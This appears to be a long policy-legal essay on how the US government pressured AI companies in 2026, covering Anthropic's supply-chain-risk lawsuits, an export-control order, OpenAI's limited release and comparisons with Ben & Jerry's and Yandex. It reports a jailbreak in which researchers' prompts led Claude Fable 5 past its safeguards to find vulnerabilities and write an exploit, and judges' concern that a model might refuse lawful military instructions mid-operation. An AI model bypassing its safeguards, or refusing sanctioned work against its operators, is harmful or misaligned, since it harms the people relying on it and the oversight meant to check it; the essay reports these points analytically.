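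The government's stronger fallback argument was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the trouble began only when it rejected the Pentagon's terms. The government's lawyers said officials would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

Lin found that the government had not proved this. The two bans had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared the company for classified work and praised its product. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the danger, so the refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation. This last inference is not certain, because a refusal can reveal convictions that a later signature would not change, but the government had the burden of proof.

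Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer, and *Umbehr* extended that approach to contractors. Lin thought the approach did not apply to a measure that reached every federal agency and many private companies. She added that Anthropic would win even if it did. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

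#### Notice and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away certain interests. Anthropic had no right to any particular contract, but the courts also protect people whom the government publicly disgraces while removing a legal right, such as the right to compete for public work.

In the classic case, from 1971, Wisconsin officials had posted the names of supposed heavy drinkers and forbidden anyone to sell them alcohol. Lin also cited a D.C. Circuit ruling, issued nine days before hers, that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a sensor maker, before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

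Anthropic learned the factual grounds for its designation only after it had sued. If the Pentagon had asked earlier, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could switch Claude off during an operation. Lin found no emergency that excused the Pentagon from asking. Secrecy did not excuse it either, since the government later put its entire record on the public docket.

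#### What the law allowed Hegseth to do

The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial dealings. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She replied, in effect, that contractors could not safely assume this, because the Pentagon could enforce the ban by quietly choosing other suppliers.

Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, and a company that openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's opaque model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic. Lin reasoned that if distrust were enough, the limits Congress placed on the secretary would mean nothing.

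The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nobody had recorded considering one. The Pentagon's regulations still called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael wrote his memorandum one working day after Hegseth announced the result. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the danger of future updates.

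Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit found that concern more persuasive than Lin did.

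### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

#### The refusal to suspend the exclusion

Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on 8 April. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, but described it as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

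MeriTalk noted that, in practice, contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts. Lin's injunction meanwhile left Anthropic free to work with other agencies.

The judges agreed to expedite the case and heard argument on 19 May, but it still took more than six months from filing to judgment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket shows that they ordered extra briefs in May and again in June, when they joined Anthropic's second petition to the first. By then the Pentagon had ruled on a request to reconsider the exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson voted against the second round of extra briefs.

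#### Judge Katsas's argument

The court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

His argument starts from the scope of Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On his reading, the government therefore did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when the legislative history points to a narrower set of threats.

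Katsas then had to connect this risk to Claude. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. He and Rao had raised similar worries at the argument in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

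Anthropic could build its views about warfare into a new model, and a buyer might not find out until the model refused an instruction at a bad moment. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but it cannot test every situation that might arise in a war. This is the government's strongest argument because it does not depend on Michael's mistake about remote access.

In the rest of its argument, the majority deferred to the Pentagon. It had to decide only whether the Pentagon had enough support for thinking Claude was dangerous, not whether Claude was in fact dangerous. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support". Katsas considered it Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology, and found that he had broken neither the statute nor the Constitution. The majority also accepted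 that the matter was urgent, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it attributed the "supply chain risk" designation to Anthropic's refusal to agree to contract terms, not to its speech in essays and interviews (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

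The argument is weak where it infers a hidden defect from an open refusal. Every developer trains its models to decline some requests, and all of these models are hard to inspect, so the danger that Katsas described also applies to the suppliers the Pentagon kept. Unlike them, Anthropic had stated its limits in advance. That is only weak evidence of how it might train a model, but it may be enough under such a deferential standard.

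#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented. In May, she had said that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", though Michael had tried to supply some, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

Those remarks suggest that she and Katsas disagreed about whether a supplier must intend some harm before the statute applies. The Clearinghouse's summary almost certainly omits a "not" where it describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, since that view would have been a reason to join the majority.

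#### Can both courts be right?

The two courts considered the same dispute and much of the same evidence, including Michael's memorandum. They disagreed partly because the statutes differ, with "any person" covering far more than "adversary". They also reviewed different actions. Lin judged the exclusion together with Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings, which were much harder to explain as security measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713.

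However, the rulings conflict on motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same events, so it is hard to see how he could have made one to punish speech and the other only because of a contract term.

| Measure | Reviewing court | Time in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | California | 27 February to 26 March | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
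| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | California | 27 February to 26 March | Unlawful; the government conceded that it had no statutory basis |
| Exclusion under section 3252 | California | 3 March to 26 March | Unlawful |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | D.C. Circuit | Since 3 March | Upheld; request for rehearing pending in November |

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, because he need not find any hostility or bad motive. It says Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. It also argues that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C.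 Circuit's own earlier rulings and Lin's ruling.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares the concern about contractors. It warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure how it affects them.

The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling.

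The outcome will also affect whether the exclusion counts as government coercion under a legal baseline. If the September ruling stands, the section 4713 exclusion was a lawful security measure and therefore not coercion, regardless of the harm it caused. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would still count as coercion, because the government has conceded that he had no authority to impose it.

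### What the company's structure contributed

Lin's 59-page ruling does not rely on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation or on its trust. She quotes the company's statement that dropping the two bans would erode its founding purpose, but only in her account of the facts. In Washington, the majority rejected all of Anthropic's claims, so neither its corporate status nor its trust protected it there.

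In California, the First Amendment, due process and the rule that officials need legal authority to act protected Anthropic. An ordinary corporation with Anthropic's contracts and Amodei's essays could have brought the same lawsuit and won on the same grounds. Umbehr, a rubbish hauler in Kansas, had the same right to criticise the public body that hired him, and Hesai, which is not generally considered a mission-driven company, had the same right to a hearing.

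Neither court recognised a right to keep a use restriction in a government contract. Lin protected Anthropic's freedom to explain its restrictions, in private and in public. She did not hold that the restrictions were themselves speech, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from a supplier that would not impose them. This leaves a considerable gap for a company whose mission depends on how customers use its models, because the courts may stop officials from ruining it for speaking but will not make the government accept its terms.

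#### A published mission as evidence

Anthropic's mission mattered in court as evidence rather than as law. Years of public argument about AI safety helped Lin see the dispute as part of a debate of public concern. The government had included Amodei's January essay in the official record of its decision, which made it harder for the government to claim that his opinions had played no part. A purpose written into a company's charter years earlier could also help rebut the charge that the company's stand is a publicity stunt, though Lin did not use Anthropic's charter this way.

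The speech would have supported a retaliation claim just as well without the charter. Suppose Larkfield has a trust and a public benefit purpose but has never spoken publicly about weapons. When it refuses to allow targeting, the ministry excludes it with a brief, courteous letter citing reliability. Larkfield would have little evidence of retaliation. An ordinary company would have a much better claim if its chief executive had written newspaper articles about weapons and the minister had boasted online of teaching him a lesson.

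Lin's ruling on speech depended heavily on what Trump, Hegseth and Michael had written. Another administration could prepare its risk assessment first, mention only the contract terms and keep its opinion of the company to itself. A court would then have much less reason to find retaliation, although the company might lose just as much.

A published mission can also count against a company. Michael cited public statements by Anthropic's chief executive as grounds for distrust, and the government's lawyers warned that the company might build "its moral and policy judgments" into a model without telling the Pentagon. Unlike most contractors, AI companies do train their products to behave according to certain values, and Anthropic is unusually open about doing so.

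Lin thought that Anthropic's openness was evidence against bad faith, because a company that announces its objections and offers to help its customer switch suppliers does not behave like a saboteur. This is a weaker answer to Katsas's fear of overly constrained models, since a sincere company might produce such a model because it takes its principles seriously.

If the full court accepts the majority's reasoning, a company with specific principles about military use will find it difficult to reassure the Pentagon. A promise not to interfere would not help much if officials are allowed to doubt the model itself. The company's lawyers might advise it to keep its published mission vague so that officials have less to quote, but that would also make it harder for trustees and stockholders to hold directors to the mission.

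### What the protection was worth in time

Lin stopped the most dangerous measures quickly. The ban on commercial dealings lasted 27 days, so Anthropic did not have to survive the full set of measures for the almost six months it took to reach a final judgment.

In Washington the delay favoured the government. The Pentagon had ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That deadline passed at the beginning of September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so even a victory would have come too late to meet it. According to Reuters, Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Companies generally cannot recover such losses through this kind of lawsuit, because a court can set the government's decision aside but cannot award damages.

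The exclusion has been in force for nine months. Unless the court intervenes first, the next review is the annual one that section 4713 requires, which the Pentagon carries out itself.

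## Cases in which AI companies complied

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, the Commerce Department sent the company an export-control order. Anthropic complied the same day by withdrawing its two most advanced models from all customers worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back most of a release at the White House's request. OpenAI, Google and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term, which Anthropic had rejected.

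### The export-control order

#### What prompted it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block such work. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reported that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release.

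Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government saw the researchers' report before it issued the order.

Officials had reason to take any method of bypassing the safeguards seriously, because only the safeguards kept Fable's users from accessing the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic had warned that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The officials also thought the company had dismissed their concerns. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who complained that the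 company was unwilling to address them.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives agreed in an open letter. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the problem. If Anthropic's tests are sound, this technique did not justify a worldwide recall. But officials who no longer trusted the company were also judging how it would handle the next jailbreak.

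#### Its legal form

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that the department has often used such letters to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

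Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited its power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about military intelligence use, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict all foreigners regardless of country.

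The law firm also doubts that using an AI model over the internet counts as exporting it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. Congress was considering a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests they did not already cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why access to a model is technically difficult to classify as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The government's best reply is that a rival can use a very large number of answers to train a copy, known as distillation, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay counters that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempts ordinary software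 in machine-readable form, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

Under a legal baseline, the order was therefore a lawful command if the department had the power it claimed, and coercion if it did not. On 23 June, a customer called Legion LegalTech sued, asking a court to decide whether the department had that power. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the court with much less to decide.

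In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks.

Worry about what the models could do explains the decisions to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's models better than dislike of Anthropic does, although only Anthropic received an order. OpenAI had a model with comparable abilities ready that same month, and officials restricted it too. Some observers still suspected a grudge against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. Hegseth encouraged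 that suspicion by posting two days later that events kept proving him right to have thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon, but he did not run the department that issued the order.

#### What Anthropic gave to end it

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted the order but rejected its reasoning. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a fair, transparent process.

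Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to organisations on a government list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

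In those 18 days Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

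Anthropic described the planned industry standard as voluntary, but Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls gave the company a strong reason to keep its own promises. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), he wrote that he might restore the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Those commitments cover future models as well as the two he had restricted. Bove called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

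In February, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without restrictions, but it never tested whether the Act allowed this. The Commerce Department used a power over exports to get Fable's safeguards changed, and no court ruled on that power either. The change made Fable more cautious, so it did not obviously break any commitment in Anthropic's mission. But Anthropic lost some of its freedom to decide when and how to release its next models.

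#### The board and the trust

Anthropic's two public statements on the order do not mention its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no press report describes either acting. Under the *Massey* rule, they had little to decide once the order arrived.

The trustees had more to decide in the next two weeks, when Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue and worked out what to offer. Trustees responsible for humanity's long-term benefit might be expected to have a view on promises about access to future models. If access for government testers counted as a transfer under the charter's notice rule, the trustees would have had formal notice at some point, but nobody has said whether it counted.

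### Access before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary access to new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The director relies on classified tests of the models' ability to attack computers. Officials also help choose the trusted partners who receive these models early.

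The order's disclaimer of licensing applies only to the section on early access. A later section preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. So ten days later, Lutnick could require Anthropic to get a licence without contradicting the disclaimer.

#### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launching it in late June. Before the launch, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. That seems to conflict with Axios' report two weeks earlier that officials had tried to stop Anthropic's release. The OpenAI request may instead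 be the first that a company granted.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. It had expected to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it had not expected a limit of around 20 partners or a government check on each one. Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In practice OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback.

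OpenAI's own safety rules did not require the staggered rollout. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the strongest version, Sol, stayed below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The company agreed anyway because it thought cooperation was the quickest way to a full release.

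OpenAI had just seen what could happen if it refused. When it agreed, the best models of its main competitor, Anthropic, had been offline for two weeks. David Linthicum, an analyst, had told Roytburg he expected OpenAI would now hesitate before releasing its next model. No report describes a threat to OpenAI, but with the order against Anthropic still in force, officials would hardly have needed to make one.

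The foundation's safety committee can halt releases, but that power could not help OpenAI resist a request to delay one. A committee that cared only about safety might have welcomed the request. It might also have asked why officials, rather than OpenAI, were choosing which companies could use the model to defend themselves, but neither OpenAI nor the press has said that it did.

#### From a request to a warning

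Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

His answer matters to whether the arrangement is coercive. Restricting a model because its developer skipped a voluntary review would punish the company for refusing something it may legally refuse, whereas acting on tests that show the model is dangerous would be an ordinary use of export controls, assuming they cover AI models. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening because the tests are classified. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials apparently finished the voluntary framework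 in early August but did not publish it.

When Anthropic filed to go public, it warned investors that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can face similar treatment without first quarrelling with the government.

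### The Pentagon's other suppliers

The all-lawful-uses term that Anthropic refused in February became standard for its competitors. Elon Musk's xAI, no longer a benefit corporation, accepted it for classified work that month. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the night of 27 February, a few hours after Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

OpenAI's agreement let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the company said it had kept its own limits, including bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It had tied these limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies, and planned to enforce them partly by running the models only in the cloud, behind its own safeguards. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also be involved.

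Critics noticed that a promise to follow the law would not prevent the legal surveillance that worried Amodei, and many consumers were moving to Claude. Within days Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that the models would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without another contract change.

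OpenAI thus got a term close to one of Anthropic's two bans, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. The Pentagon was willing to accept a limit on surveillance from a supplier that had already agreed to its general term. Its dispute with Anthropic was therefore more likely about who makes the final decision on military uses, as officials had said, than about surveillance itself.

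Google signed a contract in April that allowed the government to use its models for any lawful purpose, according to The Information, a technology news site. The contract also stated that neither side intended the models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Google's position had changed considerably since it left Project Maven in 2018.

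None of these three companies is known to have been threatened. By a legal baseline, the Pentagon was bargaining hard over what it would buy, and each company was free to decline. But at least those that signed after seeing what happened to Anthropic may not have felt free to do so.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated with it. Both companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which the companies say pose no immediate danger to the public.

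The companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement that announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. These measures addressed the agency's apparent concern about dangerous knowledge spreading, but the companies did not grant its main reported request. It is too early to call this a refusal, since they may still be negotiating or may have agreed to more in private.

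This request resembles the earlier example in which a security agency asks Larkfield to pause some research. The NSA may well know of systems that depend on the weakened codes, and nobody has reported that it threatened either company. But its director decides which models count as powerful enough for review before release, and both companies had seen a licence requirement take effect overnight. They would therefore find it hard to treat even a good-faith request as optional.

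### Structure, legal form and what the government wanted

The table sets these cases beside Anthropic's refusal in February.

| Company and date | Structure | Type of pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | PBC with a trust that elects directors | Hard bargaining, then threatened penalties | Refused to drop two bans, and later sued |
| xAI, February 2026 | For-profit company without benefit status | Hard bargaining | Accepted all lawful uses |
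| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | PBC controlled by a foundation | Hard bargaining | Accepted all lawful uses, then won a limit on surveillance |
| Google, April 2026 | Ordinary corporation | Hard bargaining | Accepted all lawful uses, with a statement of intent |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | PBC with a trust that elects directors | Binding order on an untested legal basis | Obeyed, objected, and made commitments about future models |
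| OpenAI, June 2026 | PBC controlled by a foundation | Informal pressure | Limited the release while objecting |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2026 | As above | Informal pressure | Restricted access to findings but announced no pause |

#### Does structure predict the response?

The Pentagon's term allows the fairest comparison, because four companies faced much the same demand. Google and xAI, which have no oversight body, accepted it, and Anthropic, which has one, refused. OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern, because it accepted even though its foundation has stronger legal powers than Anthropic's trust.

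Eldar and Ørberg's distinction between companies that carry out a mission and companies that fund one can account for OpenAI's response. But they applied it to the standoff after both companies had responded, so it has not yet predicted anything. The result could also easily be due to chance. If one of the four companies was going to refuse for reasons unrelated to structure, there was a one in four chance that it would be Anthropic.

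Anthropic's own record is stronger evidence against the idea. The company refused one department in February and obeyed another in June. The balance of its board shifted in April and May, but the trust kept the same powers throughout. Because the structure changed so little, it cannot explain why the company behaved differently, although it might have influenced both decisions.

#### Does the legal form of the demand predict it?

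The legal form of the demands explains Anthropic's two responses more easily. The company could lawfully refuse a contract term, but could not lawfully ignore an order while it was in force. However, the table includes only one binding order, which almost any company would have obeyed. When companies could lawfully refuse, the form of the demand predicted very little about their responses. One company refused the same contract term that three others accepted, and the two informal requests led to one clear agreement and one partial response.

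Officials also choose whether to make a request or issue an order, and they may base that choice on how a company has already responded. If Axios is right that officials tried to stop the release of Fable and Mythos before issuing the order, Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order. In February, the Pentagon likewise moved from bargaining to threats after Anthropic had refused for months to give up its last two bans. A company that agrees early may never receive an order, which makes informal requests look less coercive than they are.

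#### What the government asked for

Both explanations leave out what the government demanded. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen limits that the company considered part of its purpose. In June the Commerce Department wanted it to withhold a model that officials thought dangerous, and Anthropic had long argued that governments should have the power to require this. A company could refuse the first demand on principle and find the second merely misguided without changing its values.

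If the Pentagon had issued the Defense Production Act order it threatened, the case would have helped distinguish between these explanations, because the order would have been binding and would have gone against the company's mission. It would also help to have a case in which a company firmly refused a request for more caution. The reported attempt to stop Anthropic's June release may be one, but too little is known about what officials said.

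Four companies under a single administration in ten months are far too few to answer the question. The cases are also not independent, since OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic both times it agreed. The table includes only what became public, and neither companies that dropped a restriction after a telephone call nor officials whom a company turned down have much reason to announce it.

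## Evidence from companies and institutions outside AI

The AI cases are few and recent, but governments have also pressured other organisations with unusual structures or strong principles. The most useful comparisons are an ice-cream maker with an independent board, a Russian search company with a public interest foundation, the American law firms and universities that the federal government has pressured since 2025, and two email providers that resisted surveillance orders.

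### Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board at the subsidiary. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how Unilever and the board shared power. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged damaging to the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff ultimately reported.

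Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disagreements private for two decades. In July 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers because of where they live, so the Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not stop selling in the settlements while continuing to sell in Israel. Ben & Jerry's told him that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had a sentence added to the public announcement that said the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this was not its position.

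More than 30 American states already had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Israel's competition authority, which had attached conditions to the 2000 merger, told Unilever that the board's decision appeared to violate those conditions.

Judged by the law, the American states' measures were mostly legitimate, because legislatures had passed the laws years earlier and states may choose their investments. Courts have given such laws some support. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an Arkansas law that requires state contractors to promise not to boycott Israel. The court reasoned that a decision not to buy something does not express a view unless the buyer explains it. A government could make the same argument about an AI company's refusal to supply a model for some use.

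The divestments alone did not cost Unilever much. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of stock in a company worth about $150 billion. Fried and Reiter also point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value that month, but Unilever had just published disappointing results, and the press blamed rising commodity prices. Unilever also faced angry senators, several lawsuits and the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who advised its chief executive to end the boycott. Unilever had opposed the boycott from the start, so it had little reason to endure this pressure.

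In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the permanent right to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent board sued to stop the transfer. A judge refused to block it while the case continued, and the two sides settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, but the transfer stood. Even so, at least nine states still had Unilever or Ben & Jerry's on their boycott lists in March 2025.

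Ben & Jerry's board lost all its independent directors. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two members the parent company had appointed. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

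#### The argument for overrides

Fried and Reiter use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the danger that mission guardians will go too far and harm both investors and the mission. Most critics worry about the opposite, that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Nobody can dismiss the guardians, and no pay scheme can reward progress towards something as open-ended as the good of society. In Fried and Reiter's view, this explains why Anthropic's designers let a supermajority of investors override its trust. They expect the override to deter unreasonable guardians without taking power away from reasonable ones. They argue that if humanity really were in danger, most investors would not want to remove the trustees, and the rest might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

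The last part of that argument fails when the government applies the pressure. Officials who see a trust as an obstacle would welcome its removal, so investors would have more to fear from keeping the trustees than from removing them.

The Ben & Jerry's case also supports overrides less strongly than Fried and Reiter suggest. They call its board "fully insulated" because Unilever had no power to dismiss it, yet Unilever defeated the board by transferring the business the board was trying to close. Removing an override would therefore not protect an oversight body if someone else controlled the assets. The evidence for their theory is thin, because they know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and people still dispute why OpenAI's board acted as it did in 2023. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes in the paper.

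AI companies could face similar pressure through their business partners. State officials could make Mittal's decision expensive for Unilever, so they did not need to persuade her. Microsoft has long-term rights to OpenAI's technology and sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, so a government that could not get what it wanted from OpenAI's foundation might pressure Microsoft instead. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a parent company that can overrule it. Unilever could give up its Israeli ice-cream business without much affecting the rest of the group, whereas an AI company's main models are most of its business.

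### Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's most popular search engine. In 2019 its parent was a Dutch-registered company listed in New York, which worried the Kremlin. IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share* reports that a bill in the Russian parliament would have capped foreign ownership of the company at 20 percent. A later draft raised the cap to 49 percent, but investors still feared that the state would take control.

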